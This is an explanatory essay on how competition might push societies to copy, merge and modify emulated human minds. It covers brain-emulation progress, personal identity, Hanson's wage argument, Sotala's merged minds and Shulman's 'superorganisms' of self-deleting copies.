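# Competitive pressure to copy, merge and modify minds

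## What it means to break the boundaries of an individual mind

A few writers on the future of technology have argued that competition between workers, firms or armies could push societies into copying, merging and modifying minds, even when most people in them would rather not. None of these practices exists yet. The literature on them is small and consists mostly of essays and working papers. All of it is speculative, because it applies ideas from economics, biology and computer science to machines that nobody has built.

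A person today has one body and one stream of experience. Her memories are private. She can describe a holiday to a friend, but the friend will remember only the description. Nobody can duplicate her or join her mind to someone else's. Votes, salaries, prison sentences and debts all depend on these facts, because they require that officials can count people and that whoever signed an agreement is still the one who must pay. Because people can't be copied, an employer who wants a second engineer as good as the first has to find or train one.

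### Emulation

Most of the argument assumes emulation, meaning a software model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would. Many sources call such a model an "upload", and some call it an "em". *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the method that many expect to work first. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, record where the neurons in each layer lie and how they connect, and load the data into a computer model of neural behaviour. The original brain would not survive. The resulting mind would be a program, and whoever controlled the hardware could copy, pause, speed up or edit it.

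In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it only matches the outputs of the original, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate her style and opinions well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. By this standard, the "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford announced in November 2026 looks like a simulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people.

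The same distinction lay behind a public dispute in March 2026, when the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the walking and grooming were routines already written into the body model, that the brain model only switched them on, and that a random signal might have produced much the same behaviour. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to make the claim without very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Robin Hanson, another adviser and the economist whose 1994 essay opened the debate about competition among uploads, reposted Hayworth's comment.

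As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain or even a mouse's. Neuroscientists do have connectomes, complete wiring maps, of a few small animals. The newest covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, and its 166,700 neurons took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). For mice, Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest densely mapped piece at one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons out of some 70 million. The largest human piece is about the same size, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. A wiring map shows which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong the signals are or how learning changes them, as Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains in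 detail. A 2024 model of the fly brain got round this by giving every neuron the same threshold and time constants. It still traced a path from the fly's sugar sensors to the neuron that extends its proboscis, and tests on live flies supported some of its predictions and contradicted others. Costs are falling quickly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates that a full mouse map would take about five years and $100 million, down from a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and billions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and "a few decades" for a human one. These forecasts come from people who work in the field, and nobody has a track record of predicting this.

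### Four practices and their ordinary relatives

Copying means making a second running mind from the full state of an existing one. The nearest thing today is having a child, but a child inherits none of her parents' memories and needs some twenty years before she can do a parent's job, whereas a copy of a surgeon knows how to operate as soon as it starts running. In the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines digital people who at first think just like the humans they came from, then drift apart from them as their experiences differ. The original and the copy share a past, but each has its own interests from the moment of copying.

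Merging means joining two or more minds so closely that each can consciously recall what the others can. Conversation also moves knowledge between minds, but only after the speaker has put it into words and the listener has interpreted them. Sebo's *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* counts two minds as directly connected if one can deposit an experience in memory for the other to recall later, without communicating it. The paper gives the Hogan twins as a living example that comes close. They are conjoined, and a bridge of tissue links their brains at the thalamus, a relay station for the senses. They report seeing through each other's eyes and thinking each other's thoughts, and they can switch between joint and separate control of some limbs. Much of this evidence comes from the twins' own reports, and shared sight falls well short of shared recall. Still, the case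 suggests that human minds are separate because of how brains are wired, and that different wiring can make them less separate.

Modification means editing a mind's abilities, motives or structure directly. People now change themselves by learning, which takes practice and experience and leaves most of their motives unchanged. A programmer who understood an emulation well enough could make it more diligent or less homesick overnight, and could test the edit on a copy first. But understanding a mind that well is much harder than running one. A technician can copy a file without knowing what any line of it does, so copying minds could become possible long before editing them usefully.

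The last practice is division into modules. A module is a part of a mind, such as its arithmetic or language ability, that its owner can run, sell or replace separately. Delegation is the familiar version. A manager who hands her accounts to a bookkeeper keeps her own ability to add, and she relies on a whole person who has needs and worries of his own. If she instead replaced her arithmetic ability with a better module, she would lose part of her own mind, and the firm that made the module would be selling her a skill without the rest of a person.

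### Whether the copy is the same person

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and the two main accounts both face problems once a person can branch. On the bodily account, which Chalmers calls biological, a person survives if her brain or organism does. On the psychological account, she survives through psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a woman of sixty to the girl she was at ten. In ordinary life the accounts nearly always agree, because a person's memories stay in her body.

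Chalmers imagines a scanner that uploads Dave without harming him, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Both have Dave's memories and character, so the psychological account seems to make each of them Dave. But then they would be the same person as each other, even though they are now thinking different thoughts in different places. One solution is to say that Dave survives as whichever candidate is his closest continuer. That makes BioDave Dave while he lives, but it also means that destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave without changing anything about DigiDave. Derek Parfit held instead that Dave is strictly identical to neither, but stands to both in the relation that matters in survival. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't settle practical questions such as who owns Dave's house.

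The bodily account also has trouble with branching, though not in this case, since only BioDave has the body. Suppose surgeons separate the two hemispheres of a brain and house them in different bodies, and both go on working. Each half is living tissue from the original, so neither has the better claim to be the original person. The account helps even less when an emulation copies itself, because neither emulation has a biological body that could settle which is the original. Gradual replacement is also a problem. If a surgeon replaces one per cent of Dave's brain with an equivalent circuit every month, Dave is wholly digital after 100 months, and a defender of the bodily account must either name the month in which he died or accept that he died gradually.

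Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but says he would hesitate before destructive uploading. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that he cites, 34 per cent leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent towards a biological one. When they were asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds her from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. If public opinion splits similarly, many people will regard a destructive scan as suicide and refuse it.

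Their refusal would not make the copies less useful. An employer who hires DigiDave gets Dave's skills whether or not DigiDave is Dave. Karnofsky goes further and argues that digital people could be enormously productive even if they were not conscious. So the philosophical dispute affects who is willing to adopt these practices, and how bad their spread would be, much more than whether they would be profitable.

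### The argument in five premises

Call a person, firm or state that uses any of the four practices an adopter, and one that refuses an abstainer. The argument then runs:

1. The practices become possible.
2. They give adopters an advantage over abstainers.
3. The advantage turns into a larger share of population, wealth or power.
4. Many people would rather abstain.
5. No arrangement binds everyone to abstain.

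The conclusion is that the practices spread anyway.

The argument needs the third premise because it relies on selection, the growth in share of whatever traits make their bearers multiply or gain resources faster, and selection acts only on advantages that adopters reinvest. Someone who edits away her need for sleep has an advantage, but if she spends the extra hours reading novels, her share of the world stays the same. The practices would spread just as well if everyone welcomed them, but the reluctance in the fourth premise makes a collective-action problem possible, in which each party acts in its own interest and together they bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could have had.

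The conclusion can follow from the premises in several ways, and authors do not always make clear which one they mean. In one of them, adopters outgrow abstainers. If the adopters' numbers grow by a fraction *a* each year and the abstainers' by *b*, the ratio of adopters to abstainers multiplies by (1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*) every year. With invented figures of 10 per cent and 2 per cent, and one adopter for every 99 abstainers at the start, the groups are equal in about 61 years, and after 61 more there are 99 adopters for every abstainer, without anyone having changed their mind. The abstainers more than triple in number in the first 61 years, so they may not feel that they are losing anything. This calculation assumes that the gap in growth lasts and that there is room for everyone. When land or energy runs short, the adopters' gains can start to reduce what the abstainers hold.

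Abstainers may also choose to change because someone pays or presses them to. An employer might offer double wages to staff who accept copying, or rents might rise until only adopters can afford them. Chalmers imagines a mild version of this, in which he must choose between uploading and staying in an "increasingly slow biological embodiment". He would be happy to upload if he could do it gradually.

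Abstainers might also adopt before they have lost anything, because they expect to lose. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) already uses this motive as a sales pitch, promising an upload that is "editable" and can "keep up with AI". People who adopt for this reason need only believe that abstainers will lose out, and that belief could be false. If enough people expect their rivals to copy themselves, they may all do it for an advantage that turns out to be small.

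Each route needs a different defence. A guaranteed income might protect people from financial temptation or pressure to adopt, but it would not stop their share of the total from shrinking. People who adopt out of fear need a credible assurance that their rivals will not adopt either.

### From Hanson to Sotala

The idea goes back at least to Hanson's 1994 essay about an economy of cheaply copied uploads. In 2004, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the worry to minds that competition edits and splits into specialised parts. In *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, posted to a mailing list for enthusiasts of such technologies, Sotala (2009) asked a question both had left open, which was whether a society of uploads would remain a society of individuals. Sotala read Hanson as assuming that anyone could copy minds freely but that the minds would stay human in every other way.

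Sotala doubted that this would last. He drew on research into distributed cognition, which treats a group of people as a single system for processing information. One study described an airliner's crew who overhear one another's radio traffic, so the other pilots begin adjusting the altitude while the captain is still talking to flight control. Sotala argued that if societies process information in this way, the fastest are the most competitive. Uploads could link their minds directly, much as parts of one brain are linked, and at high enough bandwidth the minds would probably lose some of their individuality. Copies of one person would start with an advantage, because they are built alike and can trust one another as they trust themselves. Joined minds would then "outcompete any who choose to remain as individuals".

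Sotala made that forecast on the condition that joining minds makes work more efficient, but his own example also shows a benefit of keeping them separate. When the captain mishears an instruction, the co-pilot can supply it because he heard the message separately. A crew that had merged completely might lose that check. Sotala also conceded that closely linked systems can seriously damage each other, as computer viruses have shown. His post makes a fair case that faster sharing would be an advantage, and a weaker case for merging completely into a single mind. Parts of the argument were later developed by Carl Shulman in 2010, writing on groups of copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group, and by Sotala and Harri Valpola in 2012, writing on merged minds. Hanson's version requires only that copying is cheap and that some people are willing to be copied, so it doesn't depend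 on links or loyalty between minds.

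## How cheap copying would change wages and favour the willing

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, begins the argument from copying alone by imagining an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether the world should contain more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep whatever the two can't share, such as her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with only the lawyer's knowledge. Hanson assumes this happens before anyone builds human-level AI, so employers still need human minds.

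### The lawyer and her copies

Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree to be copied if she believed the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can practise law on her first day, so this mostly depends on whether the copy's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. The lawyer may also like the company, or dislike the extra competition for work. Her minimum is the lowest wage at which she would still agree to a copy after weighing all this.

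She doesn't need savings to act on it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that lawyers earn $50 an hour, that a new computer brain costs $10,000, and that her minimum is $2 an hour, which covers electricity and everything else a copy needs. A lender can pay for the brain, and the copy can repay the loan from the remaining $48 an hour. Ignoring interest, that takes about 208 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

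Each new copy lowers pay a little, but another is worth making as long as pay stays above $2. Suppose there are a million lawyers at first, and clients together spend a fixed $50 million for each hour the profession works. Pay falls to $25 an hour with two million lawyers, $10 with five million and $2 with 25 million. By then, every lawyer whose minimum was above $2 has left. If only one lineage, meaning an original and all her copies, will work for $2, all 25 million lawyers belong to it. In practice, pay would stop falling slightly above $2, because even at $3 the loan takes 10,000 hours to repay.

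The fixed wage bill is a simplifying assumption, and the numbers change a lot without it. A common textbook formula, which Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses to argue that AI could depress human pay, sets output at *Y* = *ALᵃKᵇ*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, and *A* is the level of technology. Pay depends on how much output one more worker would add, which falls as more workers share the same machines. If *a* is 0.6 and capital stays fixed, doubling the workforce cuts pay by about 24 per cent. To bring pay from $50 down to $2, the number of lawyers would have to grow 3,125-fold, to about three billion. Applying an economy-wide formula to one profession is crude, but pay still ends at $2, the least the willing lawyers will accept, and demand affects only how many of them find work.

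Pay could hold up if capital grew as fast as the workforce, but Hanson thinks copies could multiply much faster than wealth. Even if wealth could keep pace, investors would have reason to fund another copy rather than another machine while a copy earns well above her cost, because the copy would be the better investment.

If a single lineage in this example can undercut everybody else, its members have no reason to undercut each other down to the lowest wage they would accept. If the next most willing lawyer has a minimum of $10, the copies could agree to stop at about five million, keep pay just under $10, and earn nearly $8 an hour more than they need. Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise decisions about how many to make, so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of training. He adds in a footnote that the willing must be numerous enough that they can't conspire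 to keep wages high. So "a few willing people" has to mean several competing lineages, or one whose members don't cooperate.

### Training costs, rest and the floor under wages

Hanson (2016) expanded the essay into a book-length forecast, *The Age of Em*, which refined the wage argument mostly on costs. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the wage for any type of job as the sum of three amounts: the cost of renting and running the hardware for an emulation, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job. The third amount addresses the case of a lineage that has a market to itself.

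Copying would remove most of the premium on skilled work by dividing the cost of training among the copies. Today every lawyer has to go through law school. If training one emulation costs $1 million and she then makes ten copies, each copy has to earn back $100,000. With a million copies, each has to earn back $1. In a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib for the book's release, Hanson concludes that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

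Rest also adds to hardware costs. An emulation who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies her hardware for all twenty-four. A copy who starts rested, works for eight hours and is then deleted needs only a third as much hardware time. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs", estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, and expects them to do most of the work, although what they learn on the job is lost. This requires people who accept deletion, a much more demanding kind of willingness than the lawyer's.

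An emulation's subsistence wage just covers the hardware, energy and other costs of running it. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time technicians have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink towards subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" when applied to biological humans, but thinks it would finally work for minds that people can copy like software. That seems right, because a lender can profit from financing a copy but not from financing a baby.

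Hanson stresses that emulations on these wages needn't suffer hunger, pain or squalor, since pleasant virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a brain. They would mainly lack free time. In the book's *Introduction* he calls his conclusions "educated and often weak guesses", and the factor of four is best read as one of them. The case for a large fall in wages is much stronger than the case for any particular number.

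### Who multiplies

Cheap copying also changes who the workers are. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 accept copying and their number doubles every month, while the number of unwilling people stays at 990. After ten months there are 10,240 willing people, and their share of the population has risen from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

Being rare at first delays this surprisingly little. The willing become half the population in under seven months if they start as one in a hundred, and in about twenty if they start as one in a million. The doubling time matters far more, because with one doubling a year, reaching the same 91 per cent takes a decade. Hanson expects the whole emulation economy to double roughly every month, arguing partly that today's factories can produce their own mass in machines within a few weeks or months. This looks optimistic, since a factory depends on materials and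 parts from many others. He concedes that a labour market needs time to absorb newcomers, because people learn most of a job from their co-workers.

Hanson expects the long-run winners to be people who copy themselves when it pays and who spend little on "frills" that don't make them more productive. Someone who copies herself regardless of pay ends up with many copies who can't cover their costs. Hanson distinguishes two limits at which wages might stop falling. One is a limit of values, when almost nobody capable thinks a copy worth making at the going wage. The other is a limit of subsistence, when workers who live any more cheaply become too unproductive to cover their costs. With today's values, wages would reach the limit of values first, because few productive people would work for bare subsistence. But he expects values to change, because copies inherit an original's outlook far more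 reliably than children inherit their parents', and lenders would seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay.

Caplan thinks Hanson should have followed this logic further. In another post on Econlib (2016), he asks why emulations wouldn't largely be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He was criticizing the book's many predictions about emulation society, which extrapolate from what ordinary people do. The criticism has some force, though Hanson already describes most emulations as workaholics who love their jobs. But it doesn't weaken the claim that the willing would take over, and if Caplan is right, they would be even less like the rest of us.

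Something may have gone wrong even if the workers love their work. Selection produces a contented workforce by making more copies of the people whom such a life would suit, so the workers' contentment is little evidence of whether the original population would have chosen this outcome. On the assumptions here, most of that population would not have.

### What a small edge in skill is worth

Sotala and Valpola (2012) argue in *Coalescing Minds* that selection on skill could be just as severe. If the best worker in a field is a tenth of a per cent more effective than the second best, and lets employers copy him without limit, they might all choose him. In a large enough profession, he could then outnumber the second best by millions to one. Success at work has no such effect on human reproduction, they point out, since a top-earning lawyer may have no children while someone on the minimum wage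 has three.

The claim is somewhat overstated. A lawyer who is a tenth of a per cent better is worth a tenth of a per cent more pay, which is five cents an hour when lawyers earn $50 an hour and a fifth of a cent when they earn $2. If the second-best lawyer will accept that much less, he is equally good value. An edge this small therefore matters only between workers whose minimum acceptable pay is almost identical, and differences in willingness would usually outweigh it.

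Employers would also have to notice the difference. If the value of a lawyer's work varies by about 10 per cent from one case to the next, an employer would need to compare roughly 80,000 cases from each lawyer to be reasonably sure which was better. Nobody could run that test on two humans, but copying would make it feasible, because the copies could take the cases side by side from the same starting state.

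A more serious problem is that "the best worker" assumes a single ranking. Someone who is better at drafting leases may be worse at negotiating them. Each extra copy also adds less value, because the ten-thousandth takes work that the first would have turned down and tends to miss the same errors as the others. A client who wants a second opinion should be willing to pay for a different mind. Hanson conceded in 1994 that large families of copies might do badly in trades that reward creativity, though he thought standardised workers could have an advantage in contract law, where reputation counts. By 2016 he expected most wages to go to about 1,000 lineages, and expected employers to mix thinking styles within a team. A head start may also count for more than skill. Hanson suggested in the 1994 essay that if scanning a brain costs far more than copying one, the first few dozen emulations might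 fill almost all the jobs.

Most of the concentration remains even after these corrections. If fifty lineages share a profession of five million jobs, each has 100,000 copies on average and everyone else has none. "Multimillionfold" describes the extreme case, in which one lineage fills every job in a very large and uniform profession.

### Whether anyone would consent to poor copies

Hanson compares people willing to be copied to parents, who accept the expense of children when they could have a richer life without them. The comparison is only partly fair, because parents share their poverty with their children, whereas the lawyer keeps her job and her paintings while her copy lives on $2 an hour.

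Two kinds of people might accept such a deal. One would be content to live on $2 herself. The other expects to be the original and doesn't care what happens to the copy. The second kind is a bad risk for a lender, because her copy will remember agreeing to the deal in the belief that someone else would have to live with it, and may refuse to work or repay. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted. That would favour people who still accept the deal after finding out whether they are the original or the copy. Such people are probably rarer than those who would say yes to copying in an opinion poll, though nobody knows how rare. If the arithmetic above is right, being ten times rarer would delay them by only three or four doublings.

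Theft could make consent irrelevant. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of its copies might end up enslaved. He later added that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, but that wouldn't stop someone from stealing a mind whose skills were still scarce.

### Hughes's objection

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the essay in a 2004 book, calling its future a "dismal, elitist utopia". He and Hanson argued about it by email in spring 2006, and the exchange appeared in 2007 as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hanson complained that Hughes had mistaken a forecast for a recommendation. He had started with a lightly regulated world, as economists usually do, because it is the easiest case to analyse.

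Hughes also argued that governments already shape wages and could go on doing so. He proposed limits on copying, minimum wages, a cap of fifty hours' work a week, and a rule that emulations must keep at least 30 per cent of their processing time for themselves. Hanson answered that emulation wages are low because there are so many emulations, so laws that raised wages a lot would "prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing at all". Hughes agreed, and compared this to the way compulsory schooling reduced the economic incentive to have children. In the lawyer example, a legal minimum of $10 would leave room for five million lawyers instead of 25 million. Whether that is a loss depends on whether people who don't yet exist count morally. Hughes held that they have no rights. Hanson leaned towards counting them, so for him the 20 million missing lives are a real objection to the law,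 though not necessarily a decisive one.

Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about enforcement. Hanson imagined a businessman who needs 10,000 workers in a country where hardware costs $1 per emulation per year and the legal wage is $100. If he obeys the law, he pays $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to complain. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently. Hanson guessed that no regulation could keep wages above ten times their unregulated level. Hughes replied that people already evade minimum wages and speed limits, and that the sensible response is better enforcement. He expected cheap surveillance to let voters decide how strictly to enforce the rules.

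Hanson gives no calculation for his limit of ten, and his example relies heavily on the ratio of 100 to 1. If the legal wage were $2, Smith would save only $10,000 a year and might not think it worth the risk. The example also assumes that 10,000 men with Smith's ambitions will work for nothing while one of them owns the firm, even though any of them could report him. On the other hand, $10,000 worth of computing is easy to hide, unlike a sweatshop with 10,000 human workers, so Hughes's analogy with existing labour law understates the problem.

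Hughes wanted to move money from rich to poor, and Hanson kept asking who the poor would be. A million copies earning $2 an hour each could be counted as a million poor people or as one very rich lineage. An unemployed human might have far more money than any one copy but also need far more to stay alive. Hughes admitted that he found this troubling, and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

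Hanson hoped that nearly everyone could be better off, because total wealth would rise and people who owned shares in the firms lending to emulations would gain more than they lost in wages. Hughes doubted, with reason, that most people would believe this. A displaced lawyer with no investments loses $50 an hour and gets cheaper legal advice in return. She could have protected herself by buying shares beforehand, but Hanson expected that many people wouldn't. If politicians had to act, he preferred taxing copies to banning them.

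### Where the copies can sell their work

The two men did agree that minimum wages for emulations would fail if some country offered a "free wage zone", so the policy would need some form of global governance. Likewise, a few willing people are enough to push wages down only if copying is legal somewhere or easy to hide, and if buyers elsewhere can use the labour.

Contract law is close to ideal work for copied minds, because a contract can be sent across a border in a second. A country could refuse to license copied lawyers, but a local firm might still have them draft everything and pay one human to sign. Cleaning suits them much less, since somebody or something has to be in the building. For this reason, Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

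A country that kept out both the copies and their work could hold its lawyers' pay at $50. Its clients would then pay 25 times as much for an hour of advice as clients abroad, and every business that needs contracts would bear some of that cost. In the io9 interview, Hanson predicted that the few places to allow emulations early "would soon dominate the world". To do so, those places would need an advantage across most of the economy, not just cheap lawyers, and would have to keep it long enough for growth to give them power over everyone else.

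## Groups of copies whose members accept deletion

A few capable people can push wages down just by agreeing to be copied. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that if some of them also agreed to deletion, groups of their copies would get far more work out of the same computers than emulations who insist on staying alive. He argued that such groups could easily become the majority in an unregulated market.

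Shulman calls such a group a superorganism, a set of related emulations who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In the simplest case, they are all copies of one original. They still have separate streams of experience and can't read each other's thoughts.

A firm also gets many people to pursue one goal. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, quotes Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law and in 1794 called a corporation "a collection of many individuals united into one body". But employees mostly work for pay and leave when a rival pays more, and hardly any would agree to die to free up resources for the firm. Families inspire more sacrifice, and a mother might die for her son. But he may grow up to want things she hates, whereas a copy starts with all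 of its original's aims.

In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared these groups to social insects and the cells of a body. Kesebir lists five properties of superorganisms: their units communicate, act as one, differ little in what they inherit, share a common fate, and settle conflicts in the group's favour. Kesebir finds all five in human groups to some degree, but people in a group are much less closely related than bees in a hive, so a shared culture has to make them alike. Copies would be more alike than bees, since they share memories as well as a brain structure, but they would also find it easier to desert. A worker bee gains little by leaving the hive because she rarely breeds, whereas an emulation who changed her mind could copy herself and start a lineage of deserters, much as a cancer cell does in a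 body.

### Starting every task from a rested copy

The simplest of the four economic advantages Shulman describes arises because people work unevenly. They get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. A superorganism could regularly save its workers' states and choose one from when a worker was at her best. Whenever a short task arrived, an operator would start a copy from that state and delete her when she finished, freeing the computer for the next fresh copy.

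Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emulation is awake for 16 hours a day and works at an average of 0.6 of her best rate. If a unit is one hour's work at that best rate, she produces 9.6 units a day. She occupies her computer for all 24 hours, so she produces 0.4 units per hour of computing. A copy who always works at the best rate produces 1 unit per hour, which is 2.5 times as much.

But that copy doesn't know what happened after the save. If she spends 20 minutes of each hour catching up, she produces two thirds of a unit, and the advantage falls to 1.67 times. If catching up takes 36 minutes, the advantage disappears.

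Shulman's answer is to save the worker again after she has caught up. A lawyer could read a client's file for 20 minutes, and the operator could then start 60 copies of her, who each spend 40 minutes drafting a different clause. The group uses 2,420 minutes of computing for 2,400 minutes of drafting, so the advantage returns to about 2.48 times. This works only if the clauses are independent. If each depends on the one before, the copies have to work in turn, and each must read what the last one wrote. Shulman limits his estimate of a "severalfold" gain to tasks that someone can do quickly, for example in under an hour. Hanson's estimate for short-lived "spurs", a factor of two or three, is in the same range.

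A single computer that starts a new copy every hour runs 8,760 copies a year. Storing the finished copies would free the processor just as well as deleting them, but each would take up storage for an entire mind, and nobody would have a commercial reason to run them again.

### Training, loyalty and restraint

Shulman expects larger gains from experiments on training. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies of one worker by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could also try changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs or surgery. He expects most of these changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the method relies on the group being willing to delete failed copies.

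If results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the best of 1,000 copies will score about 16 per cent above the average, and the best of a million about 24 per cent. Making a thousand times as many copies therefore increases the gain by only half. Some high scores will also be due to luck, and if luck accounts for half of the variance, the real improvement from 1,000 copies is about 8 per cent. But gains compound over repeated rounds. If every round brought 8 per cent, twelve rounds would match the 2.5-fold gain from rested copies, and further rounds would add more. Nobody knows how many rounds would pass before no new methods were left to find. Shulman adds that a method that works only on the worker it was tested on is useless to rivals, so the lineage stays further ahead if its methods are more idiosyncratic.

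The same tests could measure loyalty. Examiners could put copies of one saved state through staged temptations and inspect the software directly. Every later copy from that state would start with the motives the examiners had found. Experience might change those motives, so members would consent to deletion after a limited period, before the change was large. Shulman argues that a group could in this way have any number of workers who trust each other without needing a court.

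The last advantage Shulman describes is restraint in copying. Whoever pays for the experiments has to earn the money back, and can't do so if the improved workers multiply until wages reach subsistence. Software companies have the same problem and rely on copyright, but he thinks the temptation to pirate a worker would be far greater, because labour makes up much more of a business's costs than software does. The lawyer lineage from the wage example faces the same problem among its own members. Even if they agreed to keep pay just under $10, each could gain by secretly financing one more copy, who would cost only $2 an hour. Somebody in a lineage of self-interested lawyers will probably do this, but members of a superorganism wouldn't want to.

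### Why someone might accept deletion

Shulman's definition requires only that members are willing to be deleted, whatever their reasons. One reason is a belief in psychological continuity. He suggests that, for people who believe this, being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a drunken evening, a comparison he takes from Hanson's 1994 essay. The two cases match well on the psychological account, because in both the survivor remembers the afternoon but not the evening. They are quite different on the bodily account, because the drinker's brain is still there in the morning, while whatever was running the deleted copy has stopped.

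The comparison also works better for short lives than long ones. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) says that deleting an emulation that has other copies seems "at worst like property damage", because someone can restore it from backup. A backup from an hour ago restores nearly everything, but one made before the copy spent three months on a case and made friends leaves out three months of her life. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) attributes to Hayworth the milder view that identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be permissible as long as the memories persist. That view would not justify deleting the rested copies, because nobody keeps their memories.

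Copies might also accept deletion out of devotion to a cause, which doesn't require any belief about survival. Shulman thinks a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies took over her projects and commitments. Kesebir quotes a 1959 description of this feeling in war, "I may fall, but I do not die", by a writer who believed that what was real in him would live on in his comrades. But Kesebir also finds that this loyalty emerges when a group is threatened and weakens in times of peace and plenty, so someone who would die to stop an invasion might not do so for routine work such as drafting a lease.

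Shulman also mentions consequentialists, who judge an act by how much good it does. A strict consequentialist should let another emulation replace her if the replacement will do more good, even if she is sure that deletion is death.

A group could also strengthen its members' initial willingness to accept deletion. Suppose Ann cares only about her own future selves and makes two copies, Beth and Carol. Ann cares about both, but Beth may care only about herself. Ann is more likely to get what she wants if Beth and Carol care equally about each other, so Shulman expects even a selfish founder to train her copies to be less selfish towards one another.

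### What people believe about survival

Shulman cites the teletransporter question from the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers as evidence that the necessary beliefs already exist. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a second survey, from 2020, which repeated that question and added one about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

| Question and group | Survival | Death | Other |
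| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, comparable departments | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, all respondents | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Uploading, 2020, all respondents | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

(Chalmers's own figure for 2009, 38 per cent for survival, is slightly higher. The last two rows omit people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two.)

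Shulman's point that over a third of philosophers expect to survive teletransportation still holds. The uploading result is less favorable to his argument, since about twice as many philosophers consider uploading death as consider it survival. Philosophers who accept survival in one case tend to accept it in the other, with a correlation of 0.65.

Many people seem willing to accept that one person can continue as two. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri gave 100 Americans one of two stories about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter on Earth. In one story, a single figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. In the other, a second figure also steps out on Mars and hugs Derek's mother. Of those who read about two figures, 70 per cent said that Derek hugged both women, and 56 per cent said that he was on both planets. A second experiment used a story in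 which surgeons put the halves of Derek's brain into two new bodies, and 73 per cent said that he hugged both women. The results were similar in a later version in which the two Dereks lived apart for up to a week.

Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) found something similar in *Putting your money where your self is*, a study with 1,525 participants. They described accidents that split a person in two and asked participants to divide compensation money or settle an inheritance. Most participants decided mainly by who had kept the original's memories and personality. Many identified the original with both successors at once, the answer that led to a contradiction in the case of BioDave and DigiDave.

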